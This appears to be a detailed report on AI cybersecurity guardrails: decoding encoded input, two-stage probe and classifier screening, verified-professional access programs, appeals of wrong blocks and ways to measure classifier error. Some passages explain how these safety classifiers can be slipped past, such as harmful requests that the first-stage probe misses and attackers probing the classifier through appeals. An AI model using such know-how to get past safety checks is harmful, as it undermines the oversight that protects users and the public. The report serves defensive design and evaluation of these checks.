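A guardrail can rate the content of a request only if it can read that content. One remedy is to decode base64 or hex automatically and give the classifier both versions. Consider this string from an invented Windows log:

`dwBoAG8AYQBtAGkA`

It decodes to `whoami`, with a zero byte after each letter because Windows often uses two bytes per character. The command shows which account is in use. Administrators run it to check their permissions, and intruders run it to learn what they have broken into. Decoding shows that the string is a simple command, not a hidden program, but it doesn't show who ran it or why.

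No one seems to have published a test of whether decoding first reduces wrong blocks. The nearest evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, whose newer classifiers for weapons-related requests evaluate the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it. These classifiers refused fewer production queries than earlier ones that evaluated outputs in isolation, though the researchers didn't test encoded data separately. When an analyst asks what an encoded command does, the answer usually gives the command in plain text, so a classifier of this kind could evaluate the command's meaning without a separate decoder.

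Automatic decoding also has practical problems. Ordinary text can be valid base64 by accident. For example, "password" consists of eight allowed characters and decodes to six meaningless bytes. A hash has nothing to decode, and encrypted data stays unreadable without the key. Attackers can encode a script several times, so a decoder needs to handle multiple layers, but without a limit it can waste a lot of computing time. If the limit is two layers, it will miss a script encoded three times. Decoding a login token may also copy a customer's personal details into the guardrail's records.

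Decoding can also expose security vocabulary that triggers a block, so it is most promising when the classifier also processes the user's question and can distinguish a request to explain an attack from a request to improve one.

### Two-stage checks

Having a language model read every request closely would take a lot of computing power, so Anthropic screens requests to Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in two stages. A probe first examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks by AI agents.

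In Anthropic's tests of the weapons classifiers, this two-stage design added about 1% to the cost of running the model. A probe combined with a small classifier did better than a larger classifier alone, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*.

The benefit to security users is less certain. On the weapons system, roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. Fable 5.1's probe escalates whatever it identifies as related to cybersecurity, which may be nearly everything a malware analyst sends. If the same share of her requests were blocked, her rate would be 0.9%, 18 times the weapons system's average of 0.05%. The real rate for cybersecurity could be higher or lower, but it can't be inferred from an average that includes millions of requests the probe lets through.

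Combining the scores can also carry a first-stage mistake into the final decision. Suppose the probe scores a harmless malware question at 0.9 because of its subject, and the second classifier correctly scores it at 0.2. With the weapons system's weights, the combined score is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 0.585, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the question. These scores are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published the weights for cybersecurity. A provider can check for this by counting how many wrongly blocked requests the second classifier would have allowed by itself.

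A harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier, so the second classifier can't correct the mistake. Providers therefore have reason to let the probe escalate far too many requests, which does little damage as long as the second classifier is accurate.

### Settings for individual customers

No single threshold suits both a hobbyist and a company's incident response team. Anthropic already varies the guardrails by customer, and on Opus 5 it offers to remove some blocks, including those on vulnerability research, for verified defenders. This can help with cases that no classifier could settle from the text alone, since whether a penetration test is legitimate may depend on a contract that isn't in the conversation.

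There is little evidence of how well Anthropic's approval program works. Anthropic hasn't published block rates for the same work before and after approval, and in April some approved users complained that the guardrails still blocked them on the API. An attacker who takes over an approved account would inherit its looser settings, which is one reason for Anthropic to require human review of flags in the program. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support that review, so most customers who reach Claude through Bedrock can't join.

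The settings also help only people who arrange them in advance. thezvi found it baffling that Hugging Face apparently tried to investigate its July intrusion without an exemption. It is fair to advise companies to get one before the next attack, but a company that applies during an attack may get its answer too late. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, and Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours using another model.

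## Giving verified professionals different treatment

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all loosen their cybersecurity guardrails for users whose identity and work they have checked. Claiming authorization in the prompt is a poor substitute for verification, and some models refuse more often when a prompt includes such a claim.

### Why the same request can deserve different treatment

A suspicious request is more likely to be harmful if it comes from a group with more attackers in it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary users of an invented service is an attacker, but only 1 in 20,000 verified users is. Someone pastes a disguised script and asks how it avoids detection, which attackers are 50 times as likely to ask as legitimate users. The probability that the person is an attacker is then:

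- for an ordinary user, 50 / (50 + 999) = 4.8%
- for a verified user, 50 / (50 + 19,999) = 0.25%

If answering a harmful request does 50 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than a 2% chance of being harmful. An ordinary user's request reaches that threshold when attackers are about 20 times as likely as legitimate users to send it. A verified user's request reaches it only at about 400 times. The provider should therefore block a request that falls between these two ratios if it comes from an ordinary user, and answer it if it comes from a verified one.

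Accountability also helps, because a provider that knows who its users are can permanently close an attacker's account or report the person to the police. That deters some attackers and may stop others before they do much damage, so blocking a request from these users prevents less harm than it would if the provider couldn't identify them.

The calculation depends on how well the checks keep attackers out. With 1 attacker in 2,000 verified users, the probability would be 2.4%, and the provider should block both people. No provider appears to have published the share of attackers among its verified users.

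### Anthropic's three tiers

In Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company writes that its generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". The Cyber Verification Program loosens them for approved professionals. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, all of which include the company's recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. As of December, Anthropic describes them like this:

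| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, security operations, building detection rules, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
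| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Plans | All paid plans and the API | Enterprise and the API | Enterprise and the API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

Most work with encoded data belongs in Defense Access, such as decoding a command from an intrusion log (incident response) or examining a sample's hex (malware analysis).

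Some activities remain off limits in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything the user says is meant to do harm. The program also doesn't change guardrails in other fields, such as biology, so a hospital's security team could still trigger the biology classifier while investigating an attack on a laboratory system.

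Individuals verify themselves with a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work, and organizations attest to security controls. For Defense Access, organizations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the authentication must resist phishing, and long-lived API keys will no longer work.

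Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. The organization must also show that attacking systems is its legitimate job. An in-house red team can do this with, for example, a security certificate such as ISO 27001, the name of its lead, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and evidence of the testers' skill. A testing firm needs only one strong credential, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can instead submit evidence that includes a business registration at least a year old, certifications for two testers, and a redacted report or client reference.

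For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organization together. The applicant must show that it has permission to test systems such as power grids or flight software, and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. A company doesn't qualify just by operating a power station, and Anthropic expects most such companies to need only Defense Access.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. An organization that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can join without letting Anthropic retain data from its internal work.

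Approval often has no effect until an administrator assigns access to the right people. On Enterprise plans, this means giving them a custom role, because the program doesn't cover the built-in roles. API customers have to assign access to a workspace other than the default one. In the upper tiers, every administrator takes up a seat, and an organization that exceeds its seat limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

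### What changed from the single-level program

Anthropic launched the program in April with one level of access, which covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. Only organizations in Project Glasswing, a separate program for protecting critical software, could use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted the blocks on dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

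Anthropic's September approval message, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lists "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" as examples of work the company would stop blocking. Penetration testing and red teaming now fall under Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. The October change therefore gave new individual members a stronger model, Mythos, but allowed them a narrower range of work. Existing members kept their old terms on the models they already used.

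Under the old program, a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reports being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, while Helton waited a few days. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer within seven business days. For Defense Access, it has returned to the two-day target it had before the change.

The program has become easier to join in other ways. Anthropic's original application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organizations with zero data retention as ineligible. When the program had only one tier, it was also unavailable through Google's cloud, which now offers every tier.

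### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's verified access program, Trusted Access for Cyber, already existed in April, when OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorized security testing and vulnerability research, and only organizations can apply for it.

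The tier also determines on which models the guardrails are looser. OpenAI gives these combinations:

| Models | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard guardrails, unless the organization also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard guardrails | Reduced refusals |
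| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A defender with only Blue must therefore choose between the newest general models with ordinary guardrails and older ones with looser guardrails. Defenders with Anthropic's Defense Access don't face that choice, since it includes Mythos 5.2.

To join OpenAI's program, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key registered to their account. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count as a security key. Applicants must also be at least 18 and live in a region where OpenAI offers the program. If a member's security settings or plan stop meeting the rules, OpenAI can withdraw access, and correcting the settings doesn't automatically restore it.

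Approved users don't get reduced refusals by default. In the Codex app, they have to turn on a Daybreak switch before sending a request, and API requests must specify the right tier in a field. A developer who forgets the setting could easily mistake the resulting refusal for a false positive. For GPT-6 Cyber, the organization must also register the network addresses its requests come from.

Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, is aimed at large organizations. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), it opened in September with more than 650 partners, and governments, critical infrastructure operators and major technology platforms get access first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists malware analysis and reverse engineering among the permitted dual-use tasks. Google checks each organization's background, and partners may give access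 only to internal security teams and must track how those teams use it. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google describes no application process for individuals.

Fairwind began with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026), Fairwind now also offers vetted defenders the more capable Gemini 4 Argon without cybersecurity guardrails.

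### Three users

A malware analyst at a company has the most to gain. Suppose she finds a base64 script on an infected laptop and Claude blocks her request to decode it. If her employer has Claude Enterprise, an account owner can apply for Defense Access once for the whole organization, then give her the right role. With OpenAI, her employer would apply for Daybreak Blue, and she could use GPT-6 Sol with the switch on.

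If she wants to alter the sample to test whether it can get past the company's own antivirus software, she is probably doing offensive tool development and needs Red Team Access. Her employer may decide that the extra controls aren't worth it for one test a year.

An independent bug bounty researcher with a Pro plan and an ID can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access. It allows him to confirm that a flaw is real, but not to develop a full exploit. The two may be hard to tell apart, since even *CyberDualEval*'s experts sometimes disagreed about which proofs of concept were safe. OpenAI offers him Daybreak Blue if he buys a suitable security key. To do more with either company's models, he would have to join or set up an organization that qualifies.

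If a client hires him to examine its systems, Defense Access alone doesn't cover the work. Anthropic counts rewards and vulnerability reports he pursues independently as internal use, but client work needs another approval, even if he sends the model exactly the same request.

A developer debugging a login problem pastes an expired token into Claude and asks why the server rejects it. She doesn't think of this as security work, and Anthropic's rules leave everyday secure development open to everyone, so she shouldn't need verified access. If a classifier blocks her, the block is probably a mistake.

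She could still get access through someone else's application. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for developers who do "security or security-adjacent work". On a Team plan, it applies to everyone automatically, but on an Enterprise plan, an administrator has to include her. Verified access makes no difference if her employer's credential filter blocks the request, because the request never reaches Anthropic.

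It would be strange to make a technical user show a passport and describe a security job she doesn't have just to read a token. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on tokens is the better remedy.

### Who falls outside

Users on free plans can't join Anthropic's program, even if their work is legitimate. That excludes a student learning to read malware unless she pays or her university applies. OpenAI's age limit also excludes school pupils who practice for security contests.

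Customers who reach a model through another company depend on that company for access to programs for verified professionals. Anthropic's program is still closed to most applicants on Amazon's Bedrock. According to a copy of Cursor's documentation published in June by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the coding tool offers the program only on its Enterprise plan. In the Cursor forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security apps writes that most of his prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic's form sent him to Cursor, but he couldn't find a way to apply there. Cursor replied that it was working on access and would offer it to Enterprise teams first.

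Firms that serve clients need extra permission. At Anthropic, a firm that already has a tier can apply to run a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. But it can't yet offer verified access through a product in which customers write their own prompts, so a malware analysis chatbot sold to customers is subject to the ordinary guardrails. OpenAI bars any customer-facing use of Daybreak and sends security vendors to a separate partner program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announces an expansion of that program.

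Some organizations may be refused access because of where they operate or whom they serve. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organization to hand over its access, and takes "a more cautious approach" with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A forensic laboratory that analyzes malware for the police might therefore find it harder to get access than a bank's security team doing the same analysis.

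The largest excluded group may be people whose work is flagged only occasionally. An administrator who decodes a suspicious command twice a year probably won't apply in advance, and when she needs access, even a two-day wait may be too long. A company can include such people in its application, since Defense Access has no default seat limit. A freelancer has to decide whether the identity check is worth doing for a problem that may never come up again.

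### Whether blocks fall after approval

The only published figures appear to be OpenAI's, and they are for offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
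| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard guardrails | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly everything, and Blue removes the separate checks around the model without changing its training. In one example, a user asked for a Mac tool that gets past the system's password store and decrypts browser cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without those checks, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, answered.

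The 2.0% figure is weak evidence about defensive users. Blue may help a malware analyst much more, since the outer checks are more likely to be what stops her. OpenAI didn't publish a similar test of log analysis, malware or encoded data. It also didn't report how many requests the test used, so the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% could be due to chance.

A model that refuses less often can still give worse answers. GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributes this partly to Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

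Anthropic has not published how often it blocks the same work before and after approval. It warns that members of every tier may still get refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. OpenAI also tells approved users, even those with Daybreak Red, that they may still receive safety messages or have requests sent to a fallback model.

A company can measure the effect itself by sending the same harmless tickets with and without verified access and applying McNemar's test to the pairs with different results. Anthropic lets API customers assign the program to one workspace and leave it off in another, and OpenAI's setting applies to each request. Both runs should use the same model, because comparing ordinary access to Fable with verified access to Mythos would change both the model and the access level.

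### The providers' case

Providers argue that defenders should get powerful tools before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present "a defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. Without verified access, a provider would have to apply the same guardrails to everyone, whether loose or tight. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August, defenders faced high refusal rates on many leading models.

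Vetted defenders appear to make good use of their access. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's survey of some of the partners. The survey doesn't show how many they would have found with other tools. It is also better evidence about giving experts a stronger model than about whether fewer blocks help an analyst read a log.

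Providers don't give everyone this access because attackers could use the same capabilities. OpenAI says researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. An attacker could use each exploit to turn limited access to a computer into full control of it.

### Privacy and the comparison with banks

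LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as giving security specialists access without the usual filters in exchange for closer surveillance. When a specialist is handling an intrusion, that surveillance also covers the customers whose data is in her logs. If she has an individual account, the provider can also link the investigation to her passport.

Anthropic plans to address companies' concerns about data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible organizations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. The system isn't generally available yet, and independent researchers have no equivalent. Retention is a weaker objection to joining a verification program for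 models such as Fable 5, because Anthropic retains everyone's traffic for 30 days anyway. For those models, joining mainly adds the identity check and the description of one's work.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's process includes a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks, which banks use to find out who their customers are. Banks also monitor transactions after they open an account, because proof of identity doesn't show what a customer will do later. AI providers need to monitor verified users for the same reason.

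The comparison is less reassuring in other respects. Most people can open a bank account, but only certain kinds of worker qualify for verified access, and each AI company writes its own rules. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access because of a technical error in its verification process, then apologized and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Losing access this way during an investigation could be as disruptive as the blocks that verified access was supposed to prevent.

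A provider also can't confirm whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test, which is the fact that matters most for penetration testing. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves every test, but the confirmation comes from the applicant. Applicants can still lie, though the check makes lying riskier.

### Stolen and misused accounts

Looser guardrails make approved accounts attractive targets for attackers. Physical security keys make it much harder to steal a login through a fake website, and replacing API keys every week limits how long a stolen one works. Neither measure helps much against an intruder who already controls a signed-in analyst's laptop. Red Team Access adds protections for that case, including company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing traffic, but individual members of Defense Access work on their own computers.

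Verified users often get stronger models as well as looser guardrails, so their harmful requests can do more damage. In the earlier calculation, a harmful request did 50 times as much damage as a wrong block. If access to a stronger model raised that to 1,000 times, the provider should block a verified user once a request was about 20 times as typical of attackers as of legitimate users. That is the same threshold as for ordinary users, so the greater damage would cancel the benefit of having 20 times fewer attackers. This supports Anthropic's choice to put more checks on the higher tiers. It also supports letting a malware analyst keep an ordinary model and removing its blocks on malware analysis.

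A model can also cause harm when its user is honest. OpenAI says that running models with reduced safeguards carries risks from misalignment, when a model pursues something its user didn't intend, as well as from misuse. It urges Daybreak customers who use Codex to turn on auto-review, so the provider may remove one guardrail for a verified user and recommend another. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that the company trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

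### The effect on everyone else

Verified access could lead to more over-blocking for people who don't have it. Once professionals have another way to get an answer, a wrong block on the general model seems to do less harm, which makes a lower threshold for blocking easier to defend. The users best able to recognize a classifier's mistakes also stop encountering them.

Anthropic's rules have changed in a way that fits this argument. In July, the company classed incident response as benign for Fable 5, but it now lists incident response among the uses of Defense Access. The company's models also became better at cyberattacks over those months, so the program may not be the reason for the change.

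## Appealing and correcting wrong blocks

A user who thinks a guardrail has wrongly stopped her has four possible remedies. She can report the block, seek a new decision on a rejected application for verified access, appeal a restriction on her account, or complain to the company whose tool she was using. For the first three, Anthropic and OpenAI offer these routes:

| Problem | Route | What the user supplies | Time | Reason given |
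|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block, Anthropic | "Send feedback" in the apps, `/feedback` in Claude Code | No set list | No target | Not promised |
| One block, OpenAI | `/feedback` in Codex, or Support for Daybreak members | For Support: request ID, time, model, exact error, redacted description of the task | No target | Not promised |
| Rejected application, Anthropic | Apply again after seven days | Ideally new or stronger evidence | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks or more for Red Team Access | Not promised |
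| Rejected application, OpenAI | Another attempt, if the verification page offers one | The same checks again | No target | No |
| Restricted account, Anthropic | A form shown after logging in | Access to the banned account and an explanation | No target, and slower than usual | Not promised |
| Restricted account, OpenAI | A link in the notification email, or an online form | User ID, organization ID, context | No target | Sometimes |

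### Reporting one block

Reporting a block mainly helps later users. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic invites reports from people whose legitimate work keeps triggering a switch to another model, and says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. It doesn't offer to reconsider the original request.

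The appeal process for API customers is less clear than it was in June. That month, Anthropic's developer account told them to file a "safeguard appeal form" and linked to a help page, in a post copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The help page, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, now covers bans, warnings and organizations on hold, but has no form for appealing a single blocked API request. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*, which covers an older model, directs developers to the API support team, which is probably still the best place to start.

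In September, organizations with verified access had a better option. Anthropic's approval email included a false positive escalation form and said staff would "review the specific block". Before using the form, organizations had to check that their ID matched the approval and that the work wasn't prohibited. The program's current help page doesn't mention the form and only tells blocked members to check their access settings and whether their tier covers the work. An organization that still has the email can try its link to the form, but newer members may not have one.

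In June, yurukusa suggested claiming a refund for the tokens used by a wrongly blocked request. Anthropic now says it doesn't charge for a cybersecurity block on its recent Opus and Fable models if the block comes before any output. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer still pays for the input and the partial text. A refund claim therefore makes most sense for these mid-answer blocks and for the cost of rebuilding a session.

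### Rejected applications

Before October, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered a form for reports and appeals. It now tells rejected applicants to wait seven days and apply again. If each Defense Access decision takes two days, an applicant whom Anthropic wrongly rejects once will wait about eleven days for access.

Some rejections may come from simple mistakes, such as applying from the wrong account or as an individual instead of a business. Applicants can't edit or cancel an application once they submit it, so these details are worth checking first. In October, Anthropic listed general factors in its decisions, including the nature of the work and whether it can confirm who the applicant is. But applicants who don't know which factor led to their rejection can only guess what evidence to add.

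OpenAI has become slightly more flexible about retrying failed verification. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher passed the identity check but couldn't get access. OpenAI replied that the program "does not support retries or appeals" and that staff couldn't say why the attempt had failed. The researcher wrote that a teammate got through after several tries on different devices, which suggests a technical fault. According to OpenAI's current help page, users can try again if the verification page offers the option, but support staff still can't overturn the result.

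### Restricted accounts

Users banned by Anthropic must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. An older form, Anthropic's *Account Ban Appeal*, had fields only for a name, email addresses and a message, with no prompt for request IDs or a description of the user's work. If Anthropic has put an organization on hold, a member can click "Request a review". Users who have only received a warning can contest it by email.

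Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes how the company Belo lost access to more than 60 accounts. Anthropic restored them after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation for the block was a false positive. The case had caused a public outcry by then, so it doesn't show how long an ordinary appeal takes. Other users commented that they had been submitting the appeal form for months without success.

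OpenAI's policy, *Transparency & content moderation*, says the company will reverse a restriction if the appeal succeeds, but only that it "may" give details and reasons. On the API, a restriction for suspicious cybersecurity activity apparently lasts seven days, because OpenAI tells customers to contact Support if they need access back before "the 7-day period ends". An appeal that takes a week would therefore not restore their access any sooner.

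Some users doubt that a person read their appeals. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs says OpenAI closed his account after he pasted in candidates' résumés, which were full of security terms. OpenAI rejected his appeal with a standard message and said it would not consider further appeals. A user in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* reports that an appeal was rejected within ten minutes, while others in the thread got their accounts back. A quick, standard reply suggests that the review was automated but doesn't prove it.

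Appeals can also fail because the provider hasn't yet found its mistake. After a mass suspension on 5 July, OpenAI reported in its status updates that it had resolved the affected accounts. One user in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* was still locked out, and OpenAI replied that it might have processed his appeal before the wider fix. A provider that discovers a faulty guardrail should recheck the appeals it rejected while the fault was active, without waiting for users to appeal again.

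### Blocks in another company's tool

Someone who uses a model through another company's tool may get sent back and forth between the two companies. Anthropic's form sent one Cursor user back to Cursor, while a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20* told another to ask Anthropic's support team why a request had failed.

Since October, users have been able to ask a tool's maker for an enrollment link and then apply for verified access in Anthropic's portal. The links expire quickly and exist only for tools that support the program. Verified access may prevent future blocks, but applying for it doesn't get the last block reviewed. To seek a review, a user can ask the toolmaker for the AI provider's request ID, since the ID on her screen may be the tool's own. If her employer's gateway stopped the request, she has to complain to her employer.

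### What the published counts cover

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

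Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. The figures don't show whether Anthropic banned more people by mistake or its reviewers became better at spotting mistakes. They include bans for opening an account from an unsupported country but leave out blocks on single requests.

OpenAI publishes less. For the same six months, its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. Both companies also report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to disclose how they moderate content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate data files for complaints, but those files cover only EU users of five services, which don't include Codex or the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital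 Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of claude.ai. Developers therefore can't use either report to learn how often either company's API wrongly blocks requests.

### Why reversals don't measure error

The invented service from the base-rate calculation blocked 50,945 requests, of which 49,995 were harmless. Suppose 500 of the blocked users appeal, each about one request, and 400 win. The company could truthfully report that it reversed only 0.8% of its blocks (400 / 50,945), although 98% of all its blocks were wrong.

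The reversal rate is low because hardly anyone appealed. If a more prominent button brought in 5,000 appeals and the same share succeeded, the company would reverse 7.9% of its blocks without changing the classifier. Hiding the button or rejecting every appeal would push the rate towards zero.

The success rate of appeals is also a poor measure of the error rate. Here it is 80%, which is below the true error rate. On a service where most blocks are correct, it could be above the true rate, because attackers may open a new account instead of appealing.

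Online platforms have reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* puts this at 30% of the decisions users contested, which is about three times Anthropic's latest rate. This comparison also calls for caution, because the platforms may make it easier to appeal, or their users may contest different kinds of decision.

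### Appeals that come too late

A successful appeal may come too late to be much use during a live intrusion. If Hugging Face had waited 15 hours, as Belo did, instead of switching models in July, the attacker could have had that much more time. An investigator should use a model that already works during the incident and report the block afterward.

An appeal does not help an unattended agent finish a blocked run. If a guardrail blocks an agent that is sorting security alerts at 2 a.m. and the first employee arrives at 9 a.m., nobody reads the error for seven hours, so the speed of the provider's reply hardly matters. The operator has to decide in advance what the program does after a block. On Anthropic's API, automatic fallback is off until the customer configures it. The program should try an approved fallback model once, record the event, and mark the alert as unprocessed if that fails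 too.

### What to put in a report

A good report lets a reviewer find the block and see quickly why it was wrong. Here is an invented one:

> Request `req_example`, sent to Claude Opus 5.5 through the API on 3 November 2026 at 09:14 UTC, was blocked before any output under the category "cyber". We asked "What does this command do?" about `dwBoAG8AYQBtAGkA`, which comes from a log on our own server, and expected an explanation of the command. When we asked the same question about the decoded command, `whoami`, we got an answer.

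The request ID matters most, because it may let the provider look up the original request. If the customer has an agreement that bars the provider from storing its data, the reviewer may have only the example in the appeal. yurukusa recommends including one message that passes and one that fails, as this report does. With encoded data, such a pair also shows whether the encoding caused the block.

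To find the smallest harmless example, the user should cut everything that seems irrelevant, then test what is left once in a clean session. If the short version passes, the user should say so in the report.

Removing secrets from encoded data takes extra care because a search for "password" or a customer's name won't find them inside base64. The user should decode each string, replace anything private with an invented value of the same format, and encode it again. OpenAI also asks users not to send private keys, exploit targets or other companies' confidential data unless it specifically requests them.

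### Sampling the blocks nobody appeals

A company can estimate its real error rate by checking a random sample of all its blocks. In the invented service, users did not appeal 50,445 blocks. Suppose experts check 400 of these at random and find that 392 were wrong. The error rate among unappealed blocks is then about 98%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Adding the 400 successful appeals gives roughly 49,800 wrong blocks, close to the true figure.

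A random sample will contain few blocks of any rare type. If 1,000 of the unappealed blocks involve base64, a sample of 400 will include only about eight of them. The company should therefore draw an extra sample, perhaps 200, from the base64 blocks alone and report that result separately.

Two experts should label each request "harmless" or "harmful" without seeing the classifier's score. They need a third label for requests they can't judge without knowing whether the user has permission, such as those for a penetration test. Otherwise, they would have to guess, and the classifier would be trained on their guesses.

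A company that runs its own classifier can then retrain it on the new labels. It should test the new version on requests from customers whose data was left out of training, since a log excerpt that appears in both sets would make the classifier look better than it is. Real requests are particularly useful for retraining, because invented ones only partly corrected Shire and Kim's detectors.

Training only on mistaken blocks could make the classifier too permissive, so the training data also needs correct blocks and harmful requests that got through. A random sample of allowed requests is unlikely to contain a harmful one, because the invented service let through only 50 harmful requests among almost ten million. Reviewers should instead check known jailbreaks and allowed requests that scored just below the threshold. Before release, the company should compare the old and new versions at thresholds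 where both catch the same share of harmful test requests.

A customer can't retrain Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifier, but it can sample the blocks in its own logs and label them. The provider would learn more from fifty labeled blocks that all involve expired tokens than from fifty separate complaints.

The provider should also correct the account's record. Anthropic says it is starting to consider "a range of account trust signals" in its safeguards, and these may include past flags.

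### Attackers who file appeals

An attacker could use appeals to learn what the classifier lets through. She could report a disguised request for malware as a false positive, see whether the reviewer agrees, and adjust her next request. A detailed explanation of the decision would help her most, especially if it named the phrase that caused the block.

The risk that attackers will learn from appeals is a good reason to leave scores and trigger phrases out of replies. It is a weak reason to refuse to review blocks, because attackers can already tell within seconds, from the model's response, whether a request got through. A reviewer who takes two days and says only whether the block was correct tells them little more. Providers can also limit how many reports each account may file and reserve fuller explanations for verified organizations.

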